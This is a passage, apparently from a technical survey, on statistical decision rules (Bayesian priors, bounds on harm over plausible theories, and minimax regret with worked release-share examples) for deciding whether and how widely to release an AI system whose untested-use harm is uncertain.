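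*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) uses the procedure to build nine models of AI-assisted cyberattacks. To estimate annual damage for AI systems at different levels of benchmark performance, each model combines the number of attackers, how often each one attacks, the chance that an attack succeeds and the damage if it does.

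The human part of the study covered one of the nine scenarios, ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized companies. Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. Each expert estimated ten quantities at five levels of AI capability, giving a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay in that range. Professional forecasters led a discussion between the two rounds.

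The experts agreed much more about probabilities than about quantities such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack. For quantities, disagreement also grew with the capability of the hypothetical AI system. Murray and colleagues checked whether experts gave wider ranges when their estimates were far from the group's average, as they might if they took their colleagues' disagreement seriously. The correlation ranged from 0.08 to 0.8 depending on the expert, with a mean of 0.38. One expert estimated a risk factor with AI at a third of its value without AI, apparently because they had overlooked the baseline.

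For the other scenarios, Murray and colleagues had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, play five different experts. In the ransomware scenario, its probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average, but its estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. The human estimates sometimes implied an increase in total risk from AI more than ten times as large as the model's estimates did. The simulated experts also agreed with one another more than the people did, possibly because one model played all five.

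In the human results for total risk, the mean lay above the middle half of the distribution. This is awkward for the Bayesian rule, which depends on the mean. In the running example, suppose eight of nine experts put the damage from a harmful use at 10 units and the ninth puts it at 50, so the average is 14.4. With an expected untested harm rate of 25%, the ninth estimate lowers the expected net welfare of release from 0.18 to −0.18, which reverses the decision. The average is the same whether the ninth expert is the only one who has thought about the worst attacks or has made a mistake.

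Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions yet. They publish the numbers so that experts can see where they disagree, which is hard to do with words like "moderate risk".

### Bounding harm over plausible theories

Bengio and colleagues propose a more cautious use of Bayesian probabilities to check an AI system's individual actions while it runs. They use the analogy of a committee whose members hold different theories of the world, all compatible with the data and one of them true. A majority vote could miss a danger that only the correct member predicts. Acting on the highest harm probability any member gives would never underestimate the danger, but it could let one eccentric member block every action. They therefore propose using the highest harm probability among the theories that remain plausible.

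Theories are ranked by posterior probability, and a theory is plausible if its probability is at least a fraction α of the combined probability of itself and all theories ranked above it. Let P* be the prior probability of the true theory. If α is less than δP*, then with probability at least 1 − δ, the highest harm prediction among the plausible theories is never below the true harm probability.

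The guarantee requires the true theory to be on the list with a positive prior, and if that prior is low, keeping the guarantee means giving up much of the reward. Bengio and colleagues tested the method on a simulated game with 1,024 equally likely theories, in which an agent repeatedly chose among ten actions and a reward above a certain limit caused an explosion. For 95% confidence, α would have to be below 0.05/1,024, or about 0.00005. With α near zero, the safeguard rejected almost every action, so there were few explosions and little reward. With α near 1, it rejected few actions and explosions were frequent. At values in between, it performed about as well as a safeguard that averaged over all the theories.

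*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) describes a related safeguard that compares acting with doing nothing. The safeguard blocks an AI system's prediction if giving it would raise the odds of harm by more than a set factor relative to withholding it. People have to define which events count as harmful.

Both methods face the problem of beliefs that data can't revise. If two theories agree about everything observed so far but disagree about untested use, the prior alone determines their relative plausibility. The cautious version at least takes both into account if neither began with a very low probability.

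### Incredible certitude

Manski's main objection is that the probabilities are usually made up. He lists several practices that lead to incredible certitude. One is "dueling certitudes", or contradictory predictions from different assumptions, such as two developers with the same test results expecting harm rates of 25% and 35%. Another is "conflating science and advocacy", or choosing assumptions to reach a predetermined conclusion. In the main case, a developer who wants to release only has to find a prior with a mean below 31%, and no test of the same kind will contradict it.

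Dominitz and Manski extend the charge of incredible certitude to priors over assumptions. In 1977 Donald Rubin proposed that survey researchers express their uncertainty about people who did not respond as a probability distribution over how much those people might differ from respondents. Dominitz and Manski object that researchers commonly have little credible basis for choosing the distribution, even though using one seems more modest than assuming no difference at all.

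A Bayesian can reply that bounds rest on judgement too. Somebody decided that a harmful use does at most 10 units of harm and that the filter stops at least half of harmful outputs on any traffic. Manski accepts that the list of possible states is subjective, though he says it should not be arbitrary. A bound is also a rigid way to express a judgement. In the main case, an untested harm rate of 50% counts as possible and one of 51% as impossible, which nobody believes.

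Suppose the developer is only 95% sure of the filter's guarantee. A developer who uses only bounds must either trust the guarantee and keep −0.57 as the lowest net welfare, or drop it and return to −2.07. A Bayesian can spread 95% of the probability evenly over rates from 0% to 50% and the other 5% evenly over rates from 0% to 100%. The expected rate then rises from 25% to about 26%, and expected net welfare falls only slightly, from 0.18 to 0.14.

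Accepting a prior still requires more judgement than accepting a bound, because a prior confined to rates from 0 to 50% assumes the bound and adds a claim about how likely each rate within it is. But the developer only has to defend the claim that the prior's mean is below 31%. If well-informed people with different interests all expected a rate between 5% and 20%, refusing to use their estimates would be what Dominitz and Manski call nihilism. If their estimates ranged from 10% to 50%, the average would depend mostly on who was asked. Moon and Schorfheide recommend publishing the bounds and the prior within them alongside any Bayesian result, so that readers who expect a different harm rate can work out whether the decision would change.

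## The case for minimax regret

The minimax-regret rule requires only the two ends of the range for net welfare, which are −0.57 and 0.93 in the main case. The worst-case rule uses just the lower end. Two developers who follow minimax regret don't have to agree on an expected harm rate, whereas two Bayesians would.

### Distance from the best choice

Manski describes Savage's idea of regret as how sub-optimal an action is. An action's largest regret is therefore the furthest it could fall short of the best choice because of what the developer doesn't know.

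Opocher suggests imagining a policy maker who had to compensate people for whatever they lost through each wrong decision. The largest regret is the most this policy maker might have to pay. In the main case, that is 0.93 per use for withholding the system and 0.57 for releasing it in full. This counts a missed benefit the same as a net harm of equal size. Anyone who thinks that causing harm is worse than withholding a benefit has to give harm more weight in net welfare before calculating regret.

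Regret depends only on differences between actions in the same state, so minimax regret avoids the inconsistency in the cyberattack example, where release might prevent 1 unit of harm per use and the worst-case choice depended on how the developer measured welfare. Release is worth between 0.57 less and 1.93 more than withholding, whether the developer measures welfare in absolute terms or relative to withholding. Under either measure, the largest possible regret is 0.57 from releasing and 1.93 from withholding, so a developer who minimises the largest regret releases the system.

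### Deriving the two rules

Let w be the net welfare of full release, which lies between L and U, where L < 0 < U. Let a, from 0 to 1, be the share of use for which the developer releases the system. The release is then worth a · w.

If w is positive, full release would have been best, and the regret is (1 − a) · w. If w is negative, withholding would have been best, and the regret is −a · w. In both cases regret grows as w moves away from zero, so the developer only has to check the two ends of the range:

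largest regret = the larger of (1 − a) · U and −a · L

In an all-or-nothing choice, a is either 1 or 0. The largest possible regret is −L from full release and U from withholding. The developer should release if −L is smaller than U, or equivalently if the midpoint of the range, (L + U)/2, is above zero. In the main case the midpoint is 0.18, so the developer releases.

If the developer can choose any share, raising a lowers the regret from missed benefits, (1 − a) · U, and raises the regret from harm, −a · L. The larger of the two is smallest where they are equal:

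(1 − a) · U = −a · L, which gives a = U/(U − L)

*Locally Asymptotically Minimax Statistical Treatment Rules Under Partial Identification* (2023) describes this as balancing the worst-case losses from the two possible errors. The largest regret at that share is −U · L/(U − L).

| Action in the main case | Regret if no untested use is harmful | Regret if half of untested use is harmful | Largest regret |
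|---|---|---|---|
| Withhold | 0.93 | 0 | 0.93 |
| Release to 62% | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Release in full | 0 | 0.57 | 0.57 |

Manski argues for the fractional choice because it reduces the size of each possible mistake, as diversifying does for investors. In exchange, the developer gives up the chance of being exactly right. Depending on the truth about untested use, a release to 62% will turn out to have been too large or too small, unless net welfare is exactly zero.

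The share of use to which the developer releases the system depends on both ends of the range. If the possible gain were 93 instead of 0.93, the developer would release to 99% of use. If good results on a third of the untested use moved the range to [−0.08, 0.92], the share would rise to 92%. Without the filter's guarantee, the range would be [−2.07, 0.93] and the share would fall to 31%. In an all-or-nothing choice, the developer would then withhold the system, because the midpoint of the range would be negative (−0.57).

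Under minimax regret, a developer who can release a system to only some users will always release it to at least some of them unless withholding dominates. *Statistical inference for statistical decisions* (2019) describes the same pattern for two treatments with missing outcome data. Each treatment should go to some people unless one dominates the other.

Manski also gives the formula for two options whose values are both uncertain, such as an old version of a system and an update. Suppose the old version's net welfare is between 0.2 and 0.4, the update's is between −0.57 and 0.93, and any combination is possible. Keeping the old version has a maximum regret of 0.93 − 0.2 = 0.73, and replacing it has a maximum regret of 0.4 + 0.57 = 0.97. Under minimax regret, a developer that must choose one version for all users would keep the old one. A developer that can divide users between the versions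 would move 0.73/(0.73 + 0.97), or 43%, to the update.

### The Bayesian who makes the same choice

In an all-or-nothing choice, a developer who minimises the largest regret makes the same choice as a Bayesian whose expected net welfare is the midpoint of the range. In the main case, that midpoint corresponds to an expected untested harm rate of 25%, which is what a Bayesian would expect if every rate from 0 to 50% were equally likely.

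Manski shows the same equivalence for the compulsory vote described earlier. Under both approaches, the planner adopts the proposal if the share voting for it is larger than average welfare under the status quo, measured on a scale from 0 to 1. In the earlier example, average welfare is 0.5 and 90% are in favour, so the planner adopts the proposal. If average welfare is 0.8 and 70% are in favour, the planner keeps the status quo despite the majority, because people have less to gain and more to lose.

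The rule justifies the midpoint differently from a Bayesian prior, though a critic could say it amounts to one. A Bayesian has to defend the midpoint as a belief, against other priors that are also meant to express ignorance. Under minimax regret, it follows from the ends of the range. The drawback is that the rule makes no use of information about where in the range the truth probably lies. If well-informed people all expected a harm rate near 45%, a developer following the rule would still release in full unless it was willing to narrow the bounds.

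In Wald's game against Nature, with regret as the loss, the 62% release corresponds to a different prior, in which Nature picks the bad end of the range with probability 62% and the good end with probability 38%. Expected net welfare from full release is then 0.38 × 0.93 − 0.62 × 0.57 = 0, so a Bayesian with this prior would be indifferent between shares. The expected regret is 0.35 for every share. An action's largest regret can't be smaller than its average regret, so every share has a largest regret of at least 0.35. The 62% release has a largest regret of exactly this amount, so it minimizes the developer's largest regret.

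### Regret when the evidence is noisy

So far, we have assumed that the developer knows the ends of the range exactly. When test results are noisy, the developer chooses a plan before seeing the data, and the plan's regret in a given state is its average over the possible results. Manski proved in 2007 that in a choice between two actions, this average equals the probability of making the wrong choice times the welfare lost by making it. Using regret therefore addresses both of his objections to conventional hypothesis tests.

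Unlike the worst-case rule, minimax regret uses good evidence. In the earlier example, 1% of harmful systems and 99% of good ones pass the test. Never releasing has a regret of 0.93 if the system is good. Releasing only after a pass has a regret of 0.01 × 0.57 = 0.0057 if the system is harmful and 0.01 × 0.93 = 0.0093 if it is good. Its largest regret is therefore a hundredth of that of never releasing.

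Sampling error and partial identification often occur together. Qiu and Stoye (2026), in *Statistical Decisions and Partial Identification*, give a complete solution for a simple case, combining results that Stoye published in 2012 with later work by Montiel Olea and colleagues. It uses these symbols:

- w is the true net welfare of full release, with withholding set at zero.
- μ is the midpoint of the range for w. Unlimited data would reveal μ but not w.
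- k is half the width of the range, so w lies between μ − k and μ + k. The developer knows k.
- x is the developer's estimate of μ. It follows a normal distribution around μ with a known standard error σ.
- Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z.

The minimax-regret choice depends on how k compares with σ:

1. If k ≤ σ√(π/2), or about 1.25σ, release in full when x is above zero and withhold otherwise.
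2. If k is larger, calculate a cut-off q. Withhold if x is below −q, release in full if x is above q, and release to a share (x + q)/(2q) if x is in between.

The cut-off q is the only positive solution of

q/(2k) − 1/2 + Φ(−q/σ) = 0

and it is always smaller than k. When σ is close to zero, q is almost equal to k. The share is then (μ + k)/(2k), which is U/(U − L) again, because U = μ + k and L = μ − k.

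In the main case, k is 0.75 and the estimated midpoint is 0.18. The table shows how the share changes with the standard error of that estimate.

| Standard error | Cut-off q | Share released |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.75 | 62% |
| 0.4 | 0.68 | 63% |
| 0.5 | 0.54 | 67% |
| 0.55 | 0.40 | 73% |
| 0.58 | 0.25 | 86% |
| 0.6 | none | 100% |

The developer releases the system in full when the standard error is about 0.59 or higher. A developer with poor data therefore acts more boldly than one with excellent data and the same estimate.

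### Why noisier data can lead to a bolder choice

The game against Nature explains this. Qiu and Stoye say researchers found these solutions mainly by guessing an equilibrium of the game and then checking it. Nature knows the developer's plan and chooses μ and w to maximize the developer's expected regret, but it can't control the chance errors in the data.

Suppose the standard error is 0.1 and the developer plans to release in full whenever the estimate is above zero. Data this precise make the developer's behaviour predictable, and nature can exploit that by choosing a system whose midpoint is 0.14 but whose true net welfare is at the bottom of its range, −0.61. The estimate is above zero about 92% of the time, and the developer then releases a harmful system, so the expected regret is 0.56.

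If the developer uses the cut-off rule instead, it will release this system for about 59% of use on average, and the expected regret is only 0.36. Yata (2023), in *Optimal Decision Rules Under Partial Identification*, explains that randomising is needed because it makes the choice less predictable and so harder to exploit.

If the standard error is 0.6 and the developer goes back to releasing whenever the estimate is above zero, the same system gets a positive estimate only 59% of the time, so the expected regret is again 0.36. Chance errors in the data already make the choice unpredictable, so the developer has no reason to add more randomness.

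The threshold in the theorem is the value of k above which Nature can raise expected regret by making a harmful system look slightly better. Suppose the midpoint is zero and the true value is −k, so a developer who follows the sign of the estimate releases half the time. If Nature raises the midpoint by a tiny amount e, the system becomes less harmful by e, which lowers expected regret by e/2. But the chance of a positive estimate rises by e/(σ√(2π)), and each extra release adds k to the regret. Nature therefore gains when k/(σ√(2π)) > 1/2, or k > σ√(π/2).

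Yata describes another minimax-regret rule for the same problem that makes this easier to see. The developer adds enough artificial noise to the estimate to bring its total standard error up to k/√(π/2), which is about 0.60 in the main case, and then follows the sign of the result. Nearly all the noise is artificial when the standard error in the data is 0.1, but the data already contain enough noise when it is 0.6.

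Noisy data don't give better protection, despite the bolder choice. When the midpoint is zero, the true value could be +0.75 or −0.75, and the data can't show which. If the two are equally likely, every plan has an expected regret of 0.375, so no plan can guarantee less than that, however precise the data are. The cut-off rule achieves 0.375 for any standard error below about 0.6, and above that the best guarantee gets worse.

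The guarantee applies before the developer has seen any data. As Opocher points out, it concerns the method of reaching a recommendation, not the particular recommendation. A developer who has already obtained an estimate of 0.18 may reasonably ask why it should care about results it could have had but didn't. The answer depends on whether it needs to commit to release conditions in advance, for example because a regulator has to approve them.

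In practice, the strange pattern matters only when the standard error is a large fraction of k. If the developer estimated the 1% harm rate from 1,000 independent tests, the standard error of net welfare would be about 0.02, and the release share would still be 62%. The standard error could be 0.5 if the developer had to measure benefits in a small trial where results varied widely between users. The theorem also fits the running example only approximately, because it lets the midpoint take any value. In the example, the midpoint can't exceed 0.25 with the filter in place, even if no tested use is harmful.

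Montiel Olea, Qiu and Stoye (2026), in *Local Asymptotics for Treatment Choice with Partial Identification*, recommend using the theorem when the two sources of uncertainty are about equally important. If the sample is so large that only identification matters, they recommend inserting the estimated bounds into the formula for known bounds. They also justify using a normal distribution for large samples. If the width of the range stays fixed as the sample grows, too many rules look equally good in the limit, so they study a sequence of problems in which the width and the standard error shrink at the same rate.

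### More than one rule with the same guarantee

When k is above the threshold, infinitely many rules have the same largest regret, including the cut-off rule, Yata's added-noise rule and every mixture of the two. At an estimate of 0.18 and a standard error of 0.4, the developer would release the system to 63% of use under the cut-off rule and 66% under the added-noise rule. The difference is larger at an estimate of 1 and a standard error of 0.1, where the estimated range, 0.25 to 1.75, lies entirely above zero. The developer would then release in full under the cut-off rule but withhold the system from about 4% of use under the added-noise rule.

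Montiel Olea and colleagues prefer the cut-off rule because many policy makers dislike treating similar people differently. They prove that, within a broad and reasonable class of minimax-regret rules, the cut-off rule leads to a partial release for the smallest range of estimates. In their numerical example, it also has less regret than the added-noise rule at almost every value of μ, although both rules have the same maximum regret.

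The paper also calculates how large k, which sets the width of the range, could be before a policy maker should stop adopting a promising policy in full. The method was developed for studies in which an unmeasured factor may have biased the estimate. For an estimate of 0.18 with a standard error of 0.1, k could be as large as 0.194. The estimated range would then include slightly negative values, but full adoption would still be a minimax-regret choice. With a standard error of 0.4, k could be about 0.52. A developer who doubts its assumed value of k can compare that value with the limit for its own estimate and standard error.

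How a developer measures regret also affects how it divides the release. *Treatment Choice, Mean Square Regret and Partial Identification* (2023) uses the average of squared regret, which penalises large losses more heavily. Under this measure, a partial release is always best, however narrow the range.

### An application to education subsidies

Qiu and Stoye apply the theorem to a Colombian programme that subsidised students' education. Students qualified if their ability score and a measure of family wealth were both above set thresholds. They consider whether to raise the ability threshold by 8, 32 or 38 points, amounts based on changes that Colombia later made.

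The data come from students near the thresholds, where researchers can compare those who just qualified with those who just missed out. Some students who would lose the subsidy have higher scores, and the subsidy may affect them differently. Qiu and Stoye therefore assume a limit, C, on how much the subsidy's effect on college attendance can change with each point of the ability score. A C of 0.01 limits that change to 1 percentage point. The half-width k grows with C and with the size of the threshold increase, because a larger increase affects students further from the threshold.

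They take the average cost of a subsidy as $12,234 and value a student's college attendance at $59,744. Raising the threshold saves the cost of the subsidy but loses the benefit for students who would no longer attend. The estimated net loss is about $6,350 per affected student (standard error about $1,115). The table shows k and the probability with which a policy maker following the cut-off rule would raise the threshold.

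| Increase in threshold | C = 0.005 | C = 0.01 | C = 0.015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 points | k = $974; 0% | k = $1,947; 0% | k = $2,921; 0% |
| 32 points | k = $3,604; 0% | k = $7,208; 5.9% | k = $10,811; 20.6% |
| 38 points | k = $4,079; 0% | k = $8,158; 11.0% | k = $12,237; 24.0% |

In five of the nine cases the whole estimated range is below zero, so the policy maker should leave the threshold alone. In the other four, raising the threshold might do good, and under minimax regret the policy maker should raise it with a probability of between 6% and 24%. If the choice must be all-or-nothing, the policy maker would leave the threshold alone in all nine cases, because every midpoint is negative. The worst-case rule and a Bayesian prior centred on the midpoint would lead to the same decision, so the three rules differ here only if the policy maker is willing to choose at random.

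Qiu and Stoye call their choice of C ad hoc, though even the smallest value is larger than a rough estimate from the data. They also make two "leaps of faith" by assuming that they know the exact distribution of students' scores and wealth, and that the estimate is exactly normal with a known variance. The recommendation to keep the threshold is fairly robust to these assumptions, but the exact probabilities are not. For a 38-point increase, doubling C from 0.005 to 0.01 changes the probability from 0% to 11%.

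### Several sources of evidence

Yata extends the theorem to cases where a developer has results from several trials or earlier releases. The data can consist of any number of normally distributed signals, and the unknown quantity can be as complicated as a whole curve. The welfare difference between the two actions and the expected value of each signal must be linear functions of the unknown quantity.

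Yata's method looks for the case that is hardest for the decision maker. Let s be the strength of the signals, meaning how far their expected values are from zero, and let ω(s) be the largest welfare difference that the assumptions allow at that strength or below. If all signals have the same standard error σ, the hardest case is the value of s that solves

max over s of [ ω(s) · Φ(−s/σ) ]

The first factor is the possible loss, and the second is the chance that the signals favour the wrong decision. Stronger signals allow a larger loss but make a mistake less likely. If the maximum is at a positive s, the decision maker should add up the signals, using weights from the hardest case, and follow the sign of the sum. If the maximum is at zero and the range is wide compared with the standard error, the decision maker has to randomise. With one signal, ω(s) = k + s, and the condition for randomising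 is the same as in the theorem.

The method requires the set of possible truths to be convex and symmetrical. Symmetry means that if some pattern of effects is possible, the opposite pattern must be possible too. This excludes some one-sided assumptions, such as that an effect grows ever faster as conditions change. Researchers can sometimes restate such assumptions in a symmetrical form.

Yata applies the method to a programme that built primary schools in 132 villages in Burkina Faso between 2005 and 2008. The government had scored 293 villages and chosen those with the highest scores. Yata asks whether the government should also build schools in the top 20% of the villages not chosen, judging by enrolment and cost. The minimax-regret choice is not to build them, for a plausible range of limits on how quickly enrolment can change with a village's score.

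When the bounds are wide, minimax regret can discard a lot of evidence. Montiel Olea and colleagues study a policy maker who has estimates of a policy's effect in several countries and must decide for another one. The effect can differ more between countries that are less alike. If the possible difference is small compared with sampling error, the policy maker gives most weight to similar countries and some to others. If it is large, the rules they derive use only the most similar country. In their numerical example, two countries are at distances of 7.5 and 7.9 from the target, with standard errors of 3.9 and 2.4. The policy maker ignores the second estimate, though it is more precise and its country is almost as similar to the target.

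Minimax regret uses only the nearest estimate in this example because it guards against the hardest case, in which no other estimate limits the possible loss. The example assumes nothing about how the differences between models are related, so it gives no basis for treating two similar models as more informative than one. A developer with data on several earlier models might find this hard to accept, since it is more natural to think that the second model adds information.

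### Computing the rules

Few decision problems have a known exact minimax-regret solution. Qiu and Stoye list only a handful of results under partial identification, and they expect the method of guessing an equilibrium and checking it to fail on larger problems. Two recent approaches find approximate solutions by having a computer play the game against Nature many times.

Aradillas Fernández, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Epsilon-Minimax and Epsilon-Maximin Solutions of Statistical Decision Problems*, begin with a list of candidate rules and give each one equal weight. In every round, the computer finds the state in which the weighted mixture does worst, then reduces the weight of rules that do badly in that state. The final answer is the average of the weights over all rounds. If there are I candidate rules and no rule's regret is ever above M, the largest regret of the result is within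 ε of the best possible mixture after

2M² · ln(I)/ε² rounds

With 1,000 candidate rules and M equal to 1, this is about 1,400 rounds for an error of 0.1 and about 138,000 for an error of 0.01. No method of the same general type can do much better. Qiu and Stoye show that on the one-signal problem the approximate rule is very close to the exact one.

The guarantee depends on finding the worst state in each round, which can be very hard. Finding Nature's best strategy and then choosing what a Bayesian with those probabilities would choose doesn't guarantee the smallest maximum regret. In the main case, Nature's strategy makes every share equally good for a Bayesian, so full release would qualify. But full release has a maximum regret of 0.57, and the developer can achieve 0.35.

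*On the numerical approximation of minimax regret rules via fictitious play* (Guggenberger and Huang, 2024) uses an older method in which each player repeatedly chooses the best response to the average of the other's past moves. The decision maker's best response is usually quick to calculate with Bayes' rule, so the computer doesn't have to evaluate every possible plan. In one test, the decision maker had 300 success-or-failure results for each of two treatments. Symmetry simplified the problem but still left about 10 to the power of 13,637 plans that did not randomise. After 2,000 rounds, which took 51 minutes on a desktop computer, the largest regret was within 0.000001 of the known solution, 0.006940. That problem involved only sampling error, so it tests the algorithm's speed but not how well it handles partial identification.

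Finding Nature's best response is the slow part, because Guggenberger and Huang search a grid of possible states and the work grows exponentially with the number of unknown quantities. With 100 possible values for each harm rate, two kinds of untested use give 10,000 states to check in every round, and five kinds give 10 billion. A developer with negligible sampling error can avoid this search when the formula for known bounds applies, because the formula uses only the highest and lowest possible net welfare.

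## Objections to minimax regret and proposed repairs

Regret compares an action with the best one available, so the minimax-regret choice can change when somebody adds an option, even if nobody picks the new option. The statistician Herman Chernoff made this objection in 1954, and *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty* (2022) traces awareness of the problem to Savage's own 1951 paper.

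### How an unused option changes the choice

The developer in the main case deploys if the choice is all-or-nothing. A third option would be to withhold the system and build defences against similar models from other companies. If half of untested use would be harmful (the bad state), the defences are worth 0.50 per planned use. If none would be (the good state), they waste 0.10.

| Option | Welfare, bad state | Welfare, good state | Largest regret without the defences option | Largest regret with it |
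|---|---|---|---|---|
| Withhold | 0 | 0 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Deploy | −0.57 | 0.93 | 0.57 | 1.07 |
| Withhold and build defences | 0.50 | −0.10 | – | 1.03 |

The developer now withholds and builds no defences, although nothing about deploying or withholding has changed. Withholding wins only when all three options are available, and would lose a two-way choice against either of the others. In a choice between withholding and deploying, the largest regret is 0.93 for withholding and 0.57 for deploying. In a choice between withholding and building defences, it is 0.50 for withholding and 0.10 for building defences.

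This violates *independence of irrelevant alternatives*, the condition that adding an option should not change the choice among the old ones. The worst-case and Bayesian rules satisfy it. A Bayesian who thought the two states equally likely would switch from deploying (0.18) to building defences (0.20) when that option was added, but no added option could make that person switch from deploying to withholding. *Choice Structures in Games* (2023) points out that no single ranking of options can therefore describe how someone who minimises regret will choose. A description has to give the choice for each possible list of options.

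The problem remains even if the developer can divide its planned use among the three options. If the defences wasted 1.00 in the good state instead of 0.10, the developer would assign none of that use to the defences, but would still cut the share released from 62% to 29%.

### Axioms that accept the dependence

Defenders reply that regret should depend on which options were available. If the developer could have built defences and the bad state turns out to be true, the regret from deploying is 1.07, not 0.57. This explains why deploying looks worse once defences are possible, but it is a weaker justification for choosing the one option that loses to each of the other two in a pairwise comparison.

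An extra option can also make the developer worse off by its own measure, because the lowest maximum regret it can achieve rises from 0.57 to 0.93. *Anticipating Regret* (Sarver 2008) studies people who prefer fewer options because they expect to feel regret. That preference makes sense if regret is an unpleasant feeling, but a developer would not make the public any safer by discarding its plan for defences.

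Stoye (2011), in *Axioms for minimax regret choice correspondences*, derives the rule from axioms that allow the dependence but limit it. *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty* explains two of the limits:

- If the outcome of every existing option is certain, a new option cannot change the choice among them.
- If a new option is never strictly better than all the existing ones in any state, it cannot change the choice unless it is itself chosen.

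*Maximin Safety* (2015) shows that minimax regret rules out the *decoy effect*, in which people favour a product because the seller displays a clearly worse version beside it, since an option that is never best in any state cannot change the choice. A developer therefore could not tilt the choice towards release by listing a deliberately poor way of withholding the system. Building defences does affect the choice, because it would be the best option in the bad state. Somebody still has to check that each listed option is feasible, since an imaginary plan with a large benefit would affect the choice as much as a real one.

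*Weighted Sets of Probabilities and Minimax Weighted Expected Regret* (2013) compares the axioms behind expected utility, Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule and minimax regret. Only under minimax regret can the ranking of two options depend on which other options are available. Under Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule, however, mixing two options with the same third option can reverse their ranking unless the third has a sure outcome. Minimax regret avoids such reversals if every available option is mixed in the same way. Expected utility avoids both problems but requires a single probability distribution.

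Stoye uses this contrast to define ambiguity by how people choose. Minimising expected regret with one prior leads to the same choices as maximising expected welfare, so the options a person rejects do not affect what they choose. If those options do affect the choice, the person is treating the situation as ambiguous. Hayashi's *Regret aversion and opportunity dependence* (2008) derives a broader family of regret-based rules, in which people can also judge some states likelier than others. Minimax regret with several priors is a special case.

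### Many optimal rules and no dominated ones

When the range is wide compared with the standard error, there are infinitely many minimax-regret rules, including the cut-off and added-noise rules. If the range is centred on zero, any rule that releases the system for half of its use on average has an expected regret of k/2, where k is half the width of the range. Many of these rules keep regret below k/2 when the range is centred anywhere else.

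Montiel Olea and colleagues prove that all of these rules sometimes lead to a partial release if they use the same summary of the data and a better estimate never leads to a smaller release. Without the second condition, a developer could avoid partial releases by using the last digits of its estimate as a coin toss between full release and none, but a slightly better estimate might then stop the release.

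Decision theorists would normally narrow such a list by removing dominated rules. If enough data would reveal the best action, every rule is dominated except those of the form "release if the estimate is above a fixed cut-off". Under partial identification, no rule is dominated. The proof assumes that one plan, A, dominates another, B, and reaches a contradiction:

1. Take any midpoint for which the range includes both positive and negative net welfare. If the true value is positive, A must release at least as much as B on average. If it is negative, A must release no more than B.
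2. The data have the same distribution in both cases, so A and B must release the same amount on average.
3. This is true for every such midpoint. When the data are normally distributed, two plans with the same average release over a whole interval of midpoints must be the same plan, so A cannot dominate B.

Even a plan to release only after terrible results is therefore admissible. The proof assumes that noise can produce any result in any state. Montiel Olea and colleagues give a counterexample in which the estimate is never off by more than 1 and k is 1. In that case, always releasing to half of use is dominated by a plan that releases in full when the estimate is above 2, withholds when it is below −2, and releases to half in between.

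Admissibility therefore cannot help a developer choose between minimax regret and the other rules, or among the many minimax-regret rules. Montiel Olea and colleagues propose comparing rules by *profiled regret* instead. They fix something the data can reveal, such as the midpoint μ, and calculate the largest expected regret at that value:

profiled regret at μ = max over w in [μ − k, μ + k] of expected regret

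The table applies this to four rules, with k = 0.75, as in the main case, and a standard error of 0.1. The last two rows fall outside the running example, in which the midpoint cannot exceed 0.25.

| Midpoint | Cut-off rule | Added-noise rule | Follow the sign of the estimate | Always release to half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| 0.14 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.56 | 0.45 |
| 0.5 | 0.21 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.63 |
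| 1 | 0.00 | 0.08 | 0.00 | 0.88 |

Always releasing to half is admissible in the usual sense, but its profiled regret is never lower than the cut-off rule's and is usually much higher. The cut-off rule leads to a partial release least often, and it also does better than the added-noise rule when the midpoint is far from zero. Montiel Olea and colleagues prove that it has lower profiled regret at every midpoint except zero for a wide range of widths and standard errors. Exceptions are possible only when the range is barely wide enough to require a partial release.

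The choice between the two rules can change how many people a policy covers. In the earlier example of a policy maker who relies on the nearest country's trial, the effect can change by at most 2.5 units for each unit of distance. That country is 7.5 units away, so the two effects could differ by up to 18.75 in either direction. If its estimate were 18.75, the policy maker would adopt the policy for everyone under the cut-off rule but leave out about 10% of people under the added-noise rule. A critic could fairly object to leaving those people out, since both rules offer the same guarantee.

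### Regret that varies from sample to sample

Expected regret averages over all the results a test might have produced, so two plans can have the same expected regret even if one risks a much larger loss. Kitagawa, Lee and Qiu (2022), in *Treatment Choice with Nonlinear Regret*, illustrate the problem with a trial that has 100 successes, each worth +1, and 99 failures, each worth −1, where not treating is worth 0. A planner who minimises the largest expected regret would treat everyone, but would treat nobody if one of the successes had been a failure.

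They propose averaging the square of regret. This *mean-square regret* has two parts:

mean-square regret = (average regret)² + variance of regret

The variance of regret equals the variance of welfare, so the measure penalises plans whose results depend heavily on luck in sampling. When the data have only sampling error, the plan with the smallest maximum mean-square regret treats a share of

1 / (1 + e^(−2.46t))

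where t is the estimate divided by its standard error. In the trial with 199 patients, the planner would treat 54% of the population, or 46% if one success became a failure.

Kitagawa and colleagues also simulate a treatment with a true benefit of 1 and a single observation with a standard error of 1. A planner who follows the sign of the observation has a 16% chance of treating nobody and losing the whole benefit. The new plan has a 1.4% chance of losing more than 0.95, but it raises average regret from 0.16 to 0.21 and so lowers the average benefit. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much worse a large loss is than several small ones, which the data cannot settle.

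The protection also requires the planner to treat part of the population and leave the rest untreated. If "54%" means a 54% chance of treating everyone, the planner still ends up treating everyone or no one, and squaring regret gives no reason to prefer the lottery. A developer facing an all-or-nothing choice therefore gains little from this repair.

Under partial identification, the formula is the same except that a smaller number replaces 2.46. According to *Treatment Choice, Mean Square Regret and Partial Identification*, this number falls as the range widens relative to the standard error, which moves the share towards one half. If the data give no information about which action is better, the planner should treat exactly half. Under average regret, any plan that treats half on average would be equally good, including one that treats everyone or no one depending on meaningless data.

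### Keeping to the plan after seeing the data

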